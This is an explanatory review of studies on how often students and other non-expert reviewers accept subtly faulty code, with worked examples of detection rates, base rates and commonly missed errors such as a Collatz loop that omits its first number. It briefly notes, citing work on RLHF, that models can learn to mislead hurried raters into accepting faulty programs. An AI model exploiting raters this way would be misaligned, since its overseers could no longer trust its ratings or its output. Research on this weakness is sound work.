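# How Reliably Non-Expert Reviewers Detect Subtly Incorrect Code

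## What a reviewer is asked to judge, and how accuracy is measured

In code review, someone examines a program they did not write, usually to find faults before anyone relies on it. Professional programmers routinely review each other's code. People with far less skill also review code, such as students who comment on each other's homework, paid raters who score AI-written programs, and office workers who decide whether to keep a script a chatbot wrote for them. A non-expert reviewer is anyone who judges code without professional-level skill in the task at hand. The difficult case for such a reviewer is a program that runs and looks plausible but is wrong for some inputs.

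Suppose the task is to write a function that takes two lists and returns the elements they have in common, each of them once, in sorted order. A model answers with something like this, in the programming language Python:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1).intersection(l2))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found a mistake in a function by ChatGPT that had passed all the tests supplied with the task. The function collects the elements that two lists share, sorts them and returns them without duplicates. But its last line turns the sorted list back into a set, and a Python set does not preserve order. With small numbers the order is often right by chance. Given [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], the function correctly returns [2, 3]. When both lists are [6, 8, 1], it returns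 [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

A reviewer of this function has to say whether it is fully correct. Studies differ in how much help they give reviewers. In Strickroth's *Does Peer Code Review Change My Mind on My Submission?* (2023), first-semester students in Munich rated two fellow students' programs on four-point scales and commented on each, without automatic test results. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), recruited reviewers had ten minutes per program and could run it on inputs they chose.

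### Correctness and the gold label

A program is functionally correct if it produces the required output for every permitted input, regardless of its style, speed or readability. Testing cannot establish this for the function above, because it accepts infinitely many pairs of lists. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025) defines two programs as equivalent only if they agree on all inputs, and notes that evaluators in practice try a limited, hand-picked set.

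That limited set consists of unit tests, automatic checks that run the program on a given input and compare the result with the expected one. The usual rule, stated in *MultiPL-E* (2022), is that a function counts as correct if it passes all of its tests and as incorrect if it fails any. This rule does not ensure that the tests are thorough, and the number of tests varies. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of problems for scoring code-writing models) with 1,651 problems, has between 3 and 124 tests per problem, with an average of about 20. APPS, the collection of programming problems that Wen and colleagues drew from, has an average of 34.

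Under an all-or-nothing rule, very different programs all count as incorrect. Wen and colleagues show two wrong answers to the same problem, one of which passes 58.3% of the tests and the other 26.8%. Both programs are partly correct, meaning that they meet some of the specification but fail the rest, either on certain inputs or in the form of the output. A subtle error is one that leaves the program running and plausible to read, so that only close reading or the right test reveals it. Such an error may still do a lot of damage.

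Researchers score reviewers by comparing their verdicts with a reference verdict, called the gold label. In most studies, this is the outcome of the full set of unit tests. This label can be wrong for both correct and incorrect code, and when it is, the reviewer's score is wrong too.

A label is too lax when the tests miss a problem, as with the ChatGPT function above. Strickroth and Azaiz (2025), in *Qualitative Analysis of Peer Reviews of a Large Introductory Programming Course*, found another case when they checked student programs by hand. One student's linked list (a chain of linked entries that students had to build themselves) passed the test but used a ready-made Java list internally, which broke the assignment's rules. They also found labels that were too strict. The compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, rejected seven otherwise correct programs because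 the students had used umlauts, for instance in a comment, and saved the file in the wrong encoding. A student who accepted one of these programs would be marked wrong despite judging the code correctly. Sometimes the test itself is faulty, which is why Strickroth (2026), in *Evaluating the Effects of Automated Test Results, Model Solutions, and Checklists*, had to drop one assignment from the analysis.

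Whether code counts as correct can also depend on how literally one reads the task. One Munich assignment was to print odd numbers and then "Boom!", but 40 students printed "BOOM!" instead. Strickroth's test in the 2023 study accepted both because this was the first programming exercise and the slip was minor. Strickroth and Azaiz later examined a sample from the same course and listed the capitals among the errors that reviewers had overlooked. A reviewer who accepted "BOOM!" would therefore be counted as right in the first paper but wrong in the second. Liu and colleagues also complain that task descriptions often do not say which inputs are allowed or what the function should do with exceptional ones. A reviewer and a test can then disagree without either being wrong.

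Few studies ask reviewers for a yes or no, so researchers must also convert the reviewers' answers into one. Strickroth counted a program as accepted only if the student gave it full marks for both correctness and completeness. Wen and colleagues let reviewers choose one of five confidence levels, from 0% to 100%, and counted anything above 50% as acceptance. Under that rule, a reviewer who is unsure about a faulty program gets credit for rejecting it, which makes the reviewers look slightly better than they are.

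### Who the reviewers are

Most direct measurements come from students, because a programming course produces hundreds of programs and hundreds of reviewers every week. Student reviewers are beginners, but those in the Munich courses had an advantage that other non-experts lack. Each had just submitted a solution to the same assignment and so knew the task, though they may also have made the same mistake in their own solution.

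The skill of crowd workers, whom researchers hire by the task on online platforms, is harder to judge because their own reports of it are unreliable. Danilova (2021), in *Do you really code?*, gave short screening questions to people from the platform Clickworker and found that 42% of those who claimed programming skill did not meet the criteria. In *Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific* (2022), only 12% of eligible participants who claimed programming skill on Prolific, a similar platform, met the requirements. That study sought people who could use Node.js, an environment for running JavaScript, so some of those who fell short probably had other specialisms rather than overstating their skill. However, *Are You a Real Software Engineer?* (2024) cites an earlier report of participants who gave misleading information to qualify for studies. Results from "programmers" on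 these platforms are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers screened them.

End users are people who want a program for their own purposes and do not write code. *NoviCode* (2024) is a benchmark built on novices' requests for such programs, phrased in everyday language. End users know better than anyone what the program is for, but many cannot read its code. They have to judge it by what it does when they run it, and they see only the cases they try.

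Paid raters, whose verdicts are used to train AI models, vary widely in skill. For their programming study, Wen and colleagues hired 20 people, mainly college students of computer science and electronic engineering, and kept 10 after a training phase. They removed anyone who cheated or worked carelessly, and paid up to $9 for a correct and confident decision. All ten had experience with Python, so their results apply more to careful, semi-skilled reviewers than to lay people. According to Wen and colleagues, the feedback that companies collect often comes from untrained, anonymous users who may spend about a minute on an evaluation.

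These groups differ in skill, knowledge of the task, time and motive, all of which could affect the result. An error rate measured in a first-semester course is therefore only indirect evidence about raters or end users.

### Where the verdicts go

In peer review, the verdict goes back to the program's author. A student who is told that a faulty solution is perfect loses a chance to learn, and the harm mostly ends there. When a user approves faulty code written by a model, the error goes into use with the code. Raters' verdicts can have wider effects through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Developers collect human ratings of the model's outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then optimise the original model, adjusting it step by step so that its outputs earn higher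 scores from the reward model, which is far cheaper to use than paying people to rate each output.

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities in this procedure: the program's actual correctness, which is the goal; the rating a hurried human gives it; and the reward used in training, which is an automatic stand-in for that rating. If raters regularly accept a certain type of faulty program, the stand-in will tend to reward that type too, and nothing in that reward distinguishes it from one given for correct code.

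### Rates, accuracy and the mix of programs

Two rates describe a reviewer's behaviour. The detection rate (specificity, or the true negative rate) is the share of incorrect programs that the reviewer rejects. The recognition rate (sensitivity, or the true positive rate) is the share of correct programs that the reviewer accepts. The false acceptance rate, the share of incorrect programs that the reviewer accepts, is one minus the detection rate.

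Neither the detection rate nor the recognition rate means much without the other. A reviewer who rejects every program has a perfect detection rate but is useless. One who accepts 85% of programs without looking at them has a recognition rate of 85%, but also a false acceptance rate of 85%. The difference between the recognition rate and the false acceptance rate shows how skilled a reviewer is.

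In an invented example, a reviewer judges 100 programs, of which 40 are correct and 60 are incorrect. She accepts 34 of the correct programs, so her recognition rate is 85%. She rejects 30 of the incorrect programs and accepts the other 30, so her detection rate is 50%. In total, 64 of her 100 verdicts are right, which makes her accuracy 64%. People who have to use the programs will also care how many of the ones she accepts are correct, which is 34 out of 64, or 53%.

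If 90 of the 100 programs are correct and the same reviewer is exactly as good at judging each kind of program as before, she accepts an average of 76.5 of the 90 correct programs and rejects an average of 5 of the 10 incorrect ones.

| | 40 of 100 correct | 90 of 100 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition rate | 85% | 85% |
| Detection rate | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 64% | about 82% |
| Accepted programs that are correct | 53% | 94% |
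| Accuracy of someone who accepts everything | 40% | 90% |

Her accuracy has gone up by nearly 18 points although she has learned nothing. What changed is the base rate, the share of programs in the set that are in fact correct. With $b$ for the base rate, $r$ for the recognition rate and $d$ for the detection rate,

$$\text{accuracy} = b\,r + (1-b)\,d$$

and the share of accepted programs that are correct is

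$$\frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)(1-d)}.$$

When $b$ is close to 1, detection has almost no effect on accuracy. In the second pile, a person who accepts everything unread scores more than eight points higher in accuracy than our reviewer.

This happened in Strickroth's 2026 study, which asked students, among other things, whether a program was syntactically correct, meaning that it follows the language's grammar and compiles. About 91% of the reviewed programs were, so accepting every program would have been right in 563 of the 622 reviews. The students were right in 568, an accuracy of 91%, but they caught only 56% of the programs that did not compile.

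Base rates also differ between studies for reasons unrelated to reviewers. In a course, they depend on the difficulty of the exercise. In the same 2026 study, between 17% and 51% of the reviewed programs were fully correct, depending on the assignment. In an experiment, researchers can choose the base rate. Wen and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect outputs in most of their sample and reweighted the results afterwards. Comparing two studies by accuracy alone is therefore risky. Detection and recognition rates are safer to compare, but even these depend on which errors the incorrect programs contain, because obvious errors are easier to detect.

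### Reading published figures

The term "false positive" has two opposite meanings in this literature. Wen and colleagues count a verdict of "correct" as a positive, so a false positive is a faulty program that the reviewer accepted. In software testing, a positive is usually a report of a fault. When Liu and colleagues warn that invalid inputs can create false positives, they mean that a test may flag a correct program. A lower false positive rate therefore means fewer faulty programs accepted in the first sense and fewer correct programs flagged in the second.

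Error rates also depend on the denominator. In the 2023 study, Strickroth reports an overall false positive rate of 0.3, which is 669 wrongly accepted programs divided by all 2,231 reviews. Only 1,301 of those reviews were of incorrect programs, so the false acceptance rate as defined above is 669 out of 1,301, or 51%. This is the figure to compare with results from other studies.

The accuracy formula also helps catch another kind of error. Strickroth and Azaiz report a recognition rate of 42%, a detection rate of 85% and an accuracy of 57% for a sample in which 65 of 208 programs were correct. Those rates imply an accuracy of about 72%. Swapping the two rates gives about 55%, much closer to the reported 57%. The labels were most likely swapped, and if so, the paper's statement that students are better at spotting incorrect programs than at confirming correct ones is backwards.

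A reviewer can reject a program without locating its error. Strickroth and Azaiz found 11 reviews in which the student had withheld full marks without naming any fault in the comment. Most of these comments said something like "looks correct", and in one the reviewer reported being unable to compile a program that was fine. A reviewer can also find one error and miss another in the same program, which still counts as a detection. Detection is enough for keeping bad code out, but an author who wants to repair the program needs to know where the fault is, and a detection rate does not measure how often reviewers can locate it.

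## How often students accept faulty code in peer review

First-semester students in Munich gave full marks to slightly more than half of the faulty programs they reviewed. Strickroth measured this in an introductory Java course that about 900 students attended in the winter of 2021/22. Students peer-reviewed one assignment from each weekly homework sheet. Each participant had at least a week to review two randomly assigned solutions. The work was voluntary and ungraded, but students who twice failed to submit a solution or a review lost their place in the scheme, until Strickroth relaxed this rule after Christmas.

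Every student first rated her own solution, then the two others, then her own again, each time on four-point scales for correctness, completeness, readability and comprehensibility. On other homework, students could request an automatic syntax check and a function test. Strickroth withheld both during the reviews to measure the students' own judgement. Reviewers could copy a program and run it themselves, although the form did not include an instruction to do so.

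Strickroth then ran unit tests on the submissions and compared the results with the ratings, counting only full marks as acceptance. Two of the eight programming assignments left students too much design freedom for automatic tests, so the comparison covers six assignments and 2,231 reviews.

| | Program correct | Program incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 791 | 669 | 1,460 |
| Rejected | 139 | 632 | 771 |
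| Total | 930 | 1,301 | 2,231 |

The recognition rate is 85% and the detection rate is 49%, so the false acceptance rate is 51%. The paper's text gives the detection rate as 46%, but its table gives 49%, which matches the counts.

An approval from one of these students was weak evidence that a program worked, since only 54% of the accepted programs were correct. A rejection was more informative, because 82% of the rejected programs were faulty. Overall accuracy was 64%, compared with the 58% that rejecting every program unread would have achieved. Still, the students' acceptance rate was 34 percentage points higher for correct programs than for incorrect ones, a gap too large to be chance over more than 2,000 reviews.

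### Results by assignment

The detection rate stayed within a fairly narrow band while the mix of programs changed completely.

| Assignment | Reviews | Share of programs correct | Recognition rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop that prints odd numbers | 574 | 70% | 86% | 50% |
| Collatz sequence (a number series) | 510 | 37% | 83% | 40% |
| Counting letters in an array | 462 | 51% | 91% | 51% |
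| A class for fractions | 377 | 24% | 72% | 57% |
| Collections and object modelling | 180 | 11% | 84% | 48% |
| Custom exceptions | 128 | 0% | none to recognise | 46% |

None of the programs reviewed in the last assignment were correct, but 69 of the 128 reviews gave full marks. The students had no way of knowing that, unlike in earlier assignments, every program was faulty, and they approved them at roughly the same rate as they had approved faulty programs all term.

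The fractions assignment has the highest detection rate but also the lowest recognition rate. Students were harder on all its programs, good and bad, so the high detection rate probably doesn't reflect better understanding. The gap between recognition and false acceptance was 29 points, less than the 34 points for the whole course.

Students may have given some of the 669 wrong approvals out of kindness. Strickroth suggests that they often did not see smaller mistakes or did not "punish" them, and we can't tell which from the ratings. The difference matters to a student who wants to learn from a review of their code, because a reviewer who overlooks an error in the rating may still mention it in the comment. It matters less when only the rating is kept, as when a developer trains a reward model on ratings.

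The median recorded time for a review was a little over three minutes, and the median comment was 13 words long. Students later gave a median estimate of 12.5 minutes for the whole round of two reviews and the self-assessment, well above what the recorded times suggest.

### Judging one's own program

Students judged their own code even more leniently than their peers' code. For the same six assignments, Strickroth had 1,326 pairs of self-assessments, each with one from before the reviews and one from after. In 751 of these pairs, the program was faulty.

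| | Before reviewing | After reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| Own correct programs accepted | 515 of 575 (90%) | 514 of 575 (89%) |
| Own faulty programs accepted | 457 of 751 (61%) | 397 of 751 (53%) |

After reading two other solutions, students withdrew full marks from a net 60 of their own faulty programs and from one correct program. (The paper's text gives the number of such students as 40, but its reported detection rates, 39% before and 47% after, fit 60.) The false acceptance rate for their own work fell to about the same level as in their peer reviews. More than half of the students with a faulty program still considered it perfect.

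Those alternatives may not explain all of the improvement. Strickroth had no control group, for ethical reasons, so he could not check whether students would also have lowered their ratings if he had just asked them twice. Students also spent little time reconsidering, with a median of 14 seconds on the second self-assessment compared with 32 on the first. Across all eight programming assignments, students changed their correctness rating in 21% of cases, but 139 of those 329 changes were upwards, and the average fell only from 3.54 to 3.50.

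### A sample from the same course with the opposite result

Strickroth and Azaiz later drew 215 reviews at random from this course and read them closely. They concluded that students are better at detecting faults than at confirming correct code, which would reverse the 2023 result. But their rates (42% for recognition and 85% for detection) do not fit their accuracy of 57%, and swapping the two labels gives an accuracy close to 57% but not equal to it. A better fit is that the 42% may be the share of *accepted* programs that were correct, and the 85% the share of *rejected* programs that were incorrect. It is easy to divide by the row totals of a table like the one above when the column totals are needed.

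The reading can be checked. If $a$ is the share of reviews that accepted the program, the accuracy is

$$0.42\,a + 0.85\,(1-a) = 0.57,$$

which gives $a \approx 0.65$. Correct programs would then make up $0.42 \times 0.65 + 0.15 \times 0.35$, or about 33% of the reviewed set. That agrees well with 65 correct programs out of 208, given that seven programs appear twice in the sample. The recognition rate comes out near 84% and the detection rate near 44%. Whole numbers work too: 59 correct and 81 incorrect programs accepted, with 11 correct and 64 incorrect ones rejected, reproduce all three published percentages.

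These counts are reconstructed from the percentages, since Strickroth and Azaiz print none for the four outcomes. They cite the accuracy from 2023 but do not comment on the reversal. The reversal is also doubtful because their sample comes from the same course and term as the 2023 data, and most of it from the same six assignments. If students in the full set recognised 85% of correct programs, they should have accepted roughly 60 of the 70 or so correct programs in a random sample, give or take a few. A recognition rate of 42% would mean about 30. Strickroth's 2026 experiment in Munich also found students better at recognising correct code than at detecting faults.

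### The Haskell course

Strickroth thought his result contradicted earlier research, including a study from his own university. That study, Heller and Bry's *Organizing Peer Correction in Tertiary STEM Education*, evaluated a Haskell programming course with 45 students in their second to eighth semesters. The students wrote comments but gave no grades. Two members of the teaching staff independently sorted all 147 reviews, with high agreement, by whether the work was correct and whether the reviewer had called it correct. In 47% of the reviews, the reviewer correctly confirmed correct work, and in 25% the reviewer correctly reported an error. In 22%, the reviewer accepted faulty work as correct, and in the remaining 6% the reviewer objected to correct work.

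Later papers quote different error shares for this study. Strickroth gives 28%, which covers both kinds of wrong review, while Strickroth and Azaiz give 22%, which covers only the faulty work that reviewers passed. Both figures are shares of all reviews, so neither is a false acceptance rate. Faulty work made up 47% of the reviewed set, and reviewers passed 22 of those 47 percentage points. That gives a false acceptance rate of 47%, a detection rate of 53%, and a recognition rate for correct work of 89%. The results for the Haskell and Java students therefore do not contradict each other. Both groups tended to accept work too readily, and the Haskell students were only slightly better at detecting faulty work and recognizing correct work.

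Heller and Bry's reviewers, in a Haskell course, were right in 72% of cases, compared with 64% in the Java course, but about half of this difference arises because the two groups reviewed different proportions of correct work. If 53% of the work the Java students reviewed had been correct, as in the Haskell course, their accuracy would have been 68% with no change in skill.

The Haskell result is useful mainly because it does not depend on a points threshold, such as counting three points out of four as "wrong". It also suggests that the missed errors were not all subtle. Of the 232 code files students submitted, 103 did not compile and only 12 compiled but failed the tests. If the reviewed work resembled these submissions, compiling it would have exposed many of the errors that reviewers missed, and the course platform let every user run the code. The study was small, with 45 students, 18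 of whom wrote 90% of the reviews, and some exercises involved no programming.

### What carries over to paid raters

In these courses, students who reviewed work without test results detected about 44% to 53% of the faulty work. Paid raters could detect more, because they do not know the author, have no reason to be kind to a fellow student, and can be paid for being right, as they were by Wen and colleagues. They could also detect less, because they usually have not just worked on the same assignment, as the Munich students had.

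The code differs as well. In 252 of the 2,231 Munich reviews, about a fifth of all the reviews of faulty programs, the program did not compile. A developer can filter out such programs automatically before any rater sees them, leaving only faults that take reading or testing to find. The student figures are best taken as evidence that people with some training, a clear task and plenty of time can still miss half of the faulty programs, not as an estimate of how many raters would miss.

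### Marks that agree with teachers' marks

Teachers considering peer grading usually ask whether students' marks resemble their own, and the results on that question are much more encouraging. *Quality of Peer Assessment in CS1* (Hamer, Purchase and colleagues, 2009) compared 10,335 student reviews from introductory programming courses in Auckland with tutors' marks for the same programs. The correlation was 0.71 overall, 0.71 for questions on correctness and 0.53 for those on style. The average student mark was 84.7 out of 100 and the average tutor mark was 85.8, so the students were, if anything, slightly stricter.

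de Alfaro and Shavlovsky (2023), in *Dynamics of Peer Grading*, analysed 113,169 peer grades from an online grading tool, about three quarters of them in computer science. For each submission they dropped the highest and lowest grade and averaged the rest. Where instructors had also graded a good part of an assignment, this average correlated with the instructor's grade at 0.81 and differed from it by about 6 points out of 100.

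Such correlations seem hard to square with a detection rate of one half. But a correlation measures something else. For students' marks $s_i$ and teachers' marks $t_i$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum (s_i-\bar s)(t_i-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum (s_i-\bar s)^2 \,\sum (t_i-\bar t)^2}},$$

where $\bar s$ and $\bar t$ are the averages. Each mark enters only as a distance from its own group's average. If every student added ten points to every mark, $r$ would not change at all. And because large distances dominate the sums, what counts most is that both sides give low marks to the very bad programs. Whether a nearly perfect program receives 95 or 100 hardly matters.

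For a detection rate, that last distinction is everything. An invented set of ten programs shows how far the two measures can come apart:

| Programs | Teacher's mark | Students' mark |
|---|---|---|
| Four correct programs | 100 | 100 |
| Two with a slip in the output | 95 | 100 |
| One that fails on a rare input | 90 | 100 |
| One with a faulty main step | 60 | 70 |
| One that solves half the task | 40 | 50 |
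| One that barely starts | 10 | 20 |

Six of the ten programs here are faulty, and the students gave full marks to three of them, a detection rate of 50%. Most teachers would probably still accept the students' marks for grading, because the correlation is 0.99 and the average difference is 5 points.

Real marks can also combine close agreement with generosity. In *Computer support of effective peer assessment in an undergraduate programming class*, Sitthiworachart and Joy had first-year students at Warwick mark three assignments in groups of three, while two tutors marked the same work. The correlation between student and tutor marks was highest for the first assignment, at 0.85, but the students' marks for it were on average 17 points higher, and their highest mark was 99 compared with the tutors' 74. Part of this gap comes from marking custom. One tutor said he regarded 70% as a good mark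 and very rarely gave more than 80%, even for a program that students would consider perfect. So neither the gap nor the correlation shows whether students found the errors.

None of these studies reports how many faulty programs received full marks, so one cannot calculate detection rates from their results. The reviewers also had help that the Munich students lacked. At Warwick they could view automatic test results next to each program. The Auckland form had instructions to compile the program, enter a given value such as 380, and compare the output with a printed example. This reduces much of the judgement to comparing two pieces of text, which probably explains why agreement was better on correctness than on style. Students who follow such a form may well detect far more than half of the faulty programs, at least when the faults show up with the inputs on the form.

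Help of this kind does not guarantee close agreement. *From Coders to Critics* (Berrezueta-Guzman, Krusche and Wagner, 2025) compared peer and instructor scores for the maze games that 47 teams built as final projects in a first-semester course. Two other teams played each game and filled in a detailed scoring sheet. The two sets of peer scores correlated with the instructors' at 0.55 and 0.50, with average errors of about 9 and 11 points. Three quarters of the regular points were for things that a player can see or hear, such as the menu or the music, so the study provides little evidence about reading code. It does show that reviewers' own impressions are a poor check on their scoring, since all 47 teams believed that their evaluations had been fair.

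Averaging several students' marks removes errors only if the students make different ones. De Alfaro and Shavlovsky measured students' large errors against the instructor's grade and found that these errors clustered about five times more strongly on particular submissions than on particular graders. Several students misjudging the same submission was therefore more common than one careless student misjudging everything. The difference mostly vanished when the researchers used the students' own average as the truth, as one would expect if the students shared mistakes, because the average would contain those mistakes too.

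### Skill

Most of the evidence suggests that better programmers are better reviewers, though less strongly than one might expect. Hamer and colleagues divided students in Auckland into quarters by final exam result. The correlation between the marks students gave and the tutors' marks rose from 0.60 in the weakest quarter to 0.79 in the strongest. In de Alfaro and Shavlovsky's data, students whose own work was in the bottom 30% made reviewing errors about 15% larger than average. The time a student spent on a review made little difference.

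The Munich course offers the closest test of how often students accept faulty code. Students who more often submitted correct programs were slightly better at recognising correct code (correlation 0.14) and slightly more accurate overall (0.17). Strickroth found no significant link between students' success with their own programs and the rate at which they detected faulty ones. This could mean that finding faults in someone else's program is a separate skill that writing correct programs does little to train. The study may also have missed a weak link because the data are noisy. Each student judged at most twelve programs across the six assignments, and often far fewer, so an individual detection rate may rest on only three or four faulty programs.

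Heller and Bry found that students who more often reported real errors also more often confirmed correct work (a correlation of 0.44). The quality of a student's reviews did not correlate with their exam result, but this comparison covered only 32 students. The reviewers also judged their own limits poorly. Students admitted to not fully understanding the exercise in 10% of the reviews, while 28% of the reviews were wrong.

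### Practice

Two of the courses seem to show that students improve with practice. At Warwick, the gap between students' and tutors' marks shrank from 17 points in the first assignment to 7 in the second and 8 in the third, and the three markers in a group agreed with each other more often. One student described becoming less willing to give undeserved marks. But the correlation between students' and tutors' marks fell to 0.62 in the third assignment, which was the hardest and came at a busy time of term. The students had learned how generous to be, but these results don't show that they had learned to find errors.

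In Auckland, the correlation for engineering students rose between the first and second assignments in both years, from 0.52 to 0.72 and from 0.58 to 0.77. Better marking forms, rather than learning, may explain most of the rise. An instructor with long experience of peer review wrote the forms for both second assignments, while instructors new to it wrote those for the first assignments. Computer science students who used one of the experienced instructor's forms reached 0.78 at their first attempt.

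The rate at which the Munich students accepted faulty programs showed no clear trend over the term. In the six assignments, they accepted 50%, 60%, 49%, 43%, 52% and 54% of the faulty programs, and the rank correlation between this rate and the order of the assignments is about 0.09. Strickroth reports a rank correlation of 0.82, but his false positive rate is a share of all reviews. That rate rose because the assignments became harder and the share of faulty programs went from 30% to 100%, so there were more faulty programs to accept. Strickroth also found no link between the number of reviews a student had delivered and the student's accuracy.

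The detection rate neither declined nor visibly improved over the term, even though the students who stayed to the end were presumably more committed. Students spent more time on their reviews as the term went on and wrote longer comments. The programs also grew longer and more complicated, so students may have made some progress despite the constant detection rate. However, they had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because they received no training in reviewing and the teaching assistants did not discuss the reviews with them.

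## Which errors are missed, and why

The Munich students usually commented when part of a program was missing, but they rarely did so when a finished program printed the wrong thing. Strickroth and Azaiz sorted the errors in their 208 sampled programs into four types and counted the reviews that mentioned at least one error of each type. These are their counts, added up over the eight assignments:

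| Type of error | Programs with such an error | Reviews that mention one | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete solution | 31 | 22 | 71% |
| Error in the algorithm | 81 | 28 | 35% |
| Wrong output or output format | 34 | 4 | 12% |
| Wrong method signature or class name | 29 | 3 | 10% |

A method signature is a method's name and the inputs it takes. If a student gets it wrong, other code that calls the method will fail. The shares are approximate because seven programs had two reviews each. They also differ from detection rates, which include rejections that name no error.

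Some of the errors reviewers missed were trivial, such as printing "BOOM!" in capitals, which six programs did and no reviewer pointed out. Others were serious. In an assignment on collections (Java's ready-made lists and similar structures), eight programs sorted their entries in reverse order. No reviewer mentioned this, although one corrected a different error in one of the eight programs. In the assignment on fractions, seven programs used whole-number division where they needed decimals, which in Java turns 1/2 into 0. Three reviews pointed this out.

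Student reviewers mentioned errors in the algorithm in 8 of 10 cases in the first loop exercise, but in only 4 of 25 in the Collatz exercise. Strickroth and Azaiz suggest that students look at a solution's general strategy but not at every detail. That would explain the Collatz result, because most of those programs had the right strategy.

### A loop that leaves out its first number

The Collatz assignment asked for a loop that prints a series of numbers. The program takes a starting number, halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. For 5, the correct output is 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The exercise sheet included an example of the output, but 132 of the 382 submitted programs, or 35%, left out the starting number. Strickroth does not print any of them, but this loop makes the same mistake:

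```java
while (n != 1) {
    if (n % 2 == 0) {
        n = n / 2;
    } else {
        n = 3 * n + 1;
    }
    System.out.println(n);
}
```

A reviewer who checks this against the task line by line will find everything in place. The loop stops at 1, the condition separates even numbers from odd ones, each branch applies the right rule, and the last line prints the result. The fault lies in the order of the steps, because the program changes `n` before it prints anything:

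| Pass | `n` before the step | Step | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 × 5 + 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 / 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 / 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 / 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 |

A reviewer who compares the output of any run with the example can see the error, because the starting number is always missing. The error is hard to overlook in a run with 1, because the loop never begins and the program prints nothing. The obvious repair, moving the print line to the top of the loop, fails because the program would then print 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and leave out the final 1. The student has to print `n` once before the loop starts.

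In 114 reviews, students gave a program without the starting number full marks for both correctness and completeness. These were 59% of the 194 wrong approvals in this assignment. Strickroth does not report how many reviews such programs received, so their acceptance rate can only be estimated. If they were reviewed as often as other faulty submissions, they received about 175 reviews, and students gave full marks in roughly 65% of them. In the sample that Strickroth and Azaiz read closely, reviewers named the missing number in 3 of 22 cases.

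### Misreading the task, or making the same mistake

A reviewer who has misunderstood the assignment will accept a program that does the wrong thing. The Munich reviews show some signs of this. Two of the eight wrong corrections that Strickroth and Azaiz found misquoted or violated the assignment, and only about 7% of the reviews referred to the assignment text. Reviewers mentioned wrong output and wrong names least often, and a reader can find these errors only by comparing the program with the assignment text. For example, a reviewer who knows the Collatz rule may still not remember whether the series should begin with the starting number.

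Students can carry gaps in their understanding of a task from their own attempt into their review. *Reading Between the Lines*, a study of students' questions about programming tasks, cites research by Loksa and Ko in which students often began coding without fully understanding the problem. Munich students who had missed a requirement in their own solution had little reason to look for it in someone else's.

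Reviewers may also have made the author's exact mistake. Since 35% of the submitted Collatz programs left out the starting number, a similar share of the reviewers had probably left it out too. If these reviewers compared such a program with their own, they would find that the two agreed. The reversed sort order turned up again three years later, in the 2024/25 course, where an assignment on collections had the lowest share of correct programs. Strickroth attributes this mainly to collections in reverse order and missing methods. When students in different years make the same mistake, something in the task probably causes it, and reviewers are as prone to it as authors.

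Beginners also share false beliefs about the programming language. In *A Multi-National Study of Reading and Tracing Skills in Novice Programmers* (2004), Lister, Adams and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions about short pieces of code to 941 students in seven countries, most of them at or near the end of their first semester of programming. In one question, a `return` statement inside a loop ended the loop immediately. Many students did not know it would, and only 42% answered correctly. The same misconception appeared across institutions and countries. A reviewer who holds it would get the wrong result even after tracing such a loop carefully.

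It is less clear how many missed errors come from shared mistakes. Strickroth does not report the most direct test, which would compare Collatz reviewers who had printed the starting number in their own program with those who had not. If shared mistakes were the main cause, students who usually submitted correct programs should also have detected more faults in other people's. His data show no clear link between the two, which is weak evidence against shared mistakes being the main cause.

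Paid raters are less likely to bring a mistake of their own to the review, but they can still misread the task.

### Recognising a pattern instead of tracing values

An experienced reader often recognises what code is for before working through it. This is risky for a reviewer, because a faulty program usually resembles the correct one. Lister and colleagues tested this with a question containing an error much like the one in the Collatz loop. The code compares two sorted lists, 1, 2, 4, 7 and 1, 2, 5, 7. It works backwards from the end of both and adds one to a counter for each match, but it stops before comparing the first elements. The lists share three numbers, so a student who merely recognises a loop that counts common elements will answer 3, when the code counts only 2.

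Overall, 65% of the students gave the right answer. In the second-lowest quarter by test score, just over half did, and about 30% answered 3. In the lowest quarter, more students answered 3 than gave the right answer. The students were working under exam conditions, and the question told them to find out what the code does. A reviewer who hopes to confirm that a program works has less reason to be suspicious.

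Surrounding code can also mislead beginners. In another question, students had to choose the line that starts an inner loop, and 51% chose correctly. The most popular wrong answers stopped the loop one element too early. In interviews, students who made this mistake knew that the loop had to reach the last element and knew that element's index, but they overlooked that the "less than" sign excludes it. The outer loop correctly used the same condition, and one student chose it for the inner loop "because it would be the same". On the next question, which also asked for a loop condition, 73% were right, so the students knew the rule but did not apply it reliably.

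Writing down the values of variables seems to help. McCartney, Moström and colleagues (2004), in *Questions, annotations and institutions*, studied 672 answers from 56 students on this test and the pencil marks they left. Students answered correctly 75% of the time when they traced values on paper and 50% of the time when they wrote nothing. Ability may explain part of this gap, because the strongest students also traced more. Differences between institutions do not account for it, because marked answers were correct more often than unmarked ones within ten of the twelve institutions.

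The students traced values far less often when they had to judge code against a description, which is closer to a reviewer's job than working out what code does. Seven of the questions showed a complete piece of code and asked for its result. The students traced values in 61% of these answers and got 66% right. The other five questions described what the code should do and asked which of several lines would complete it. The students traced values in only 6% of these answers, left no marks in 59%, and got 54% right.

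McCartney and colleagues could not establish why the students stopped tracing where they might have needed it most. One possible reason is that checking every option would have meant four or five times the work. The students may also have found it hard to turn a written description into values they could trace. A third possibility is that they reasoned from what the code was meant to do. Perkins and colleagues had earlier found that beginners "project intentions" onto code in this way, and McCartney and colleagues saw their own students do it too. This would explain the Collatz approvals, since a reviewer who sees a loop clearly meant to print the series may never check what it prints first.

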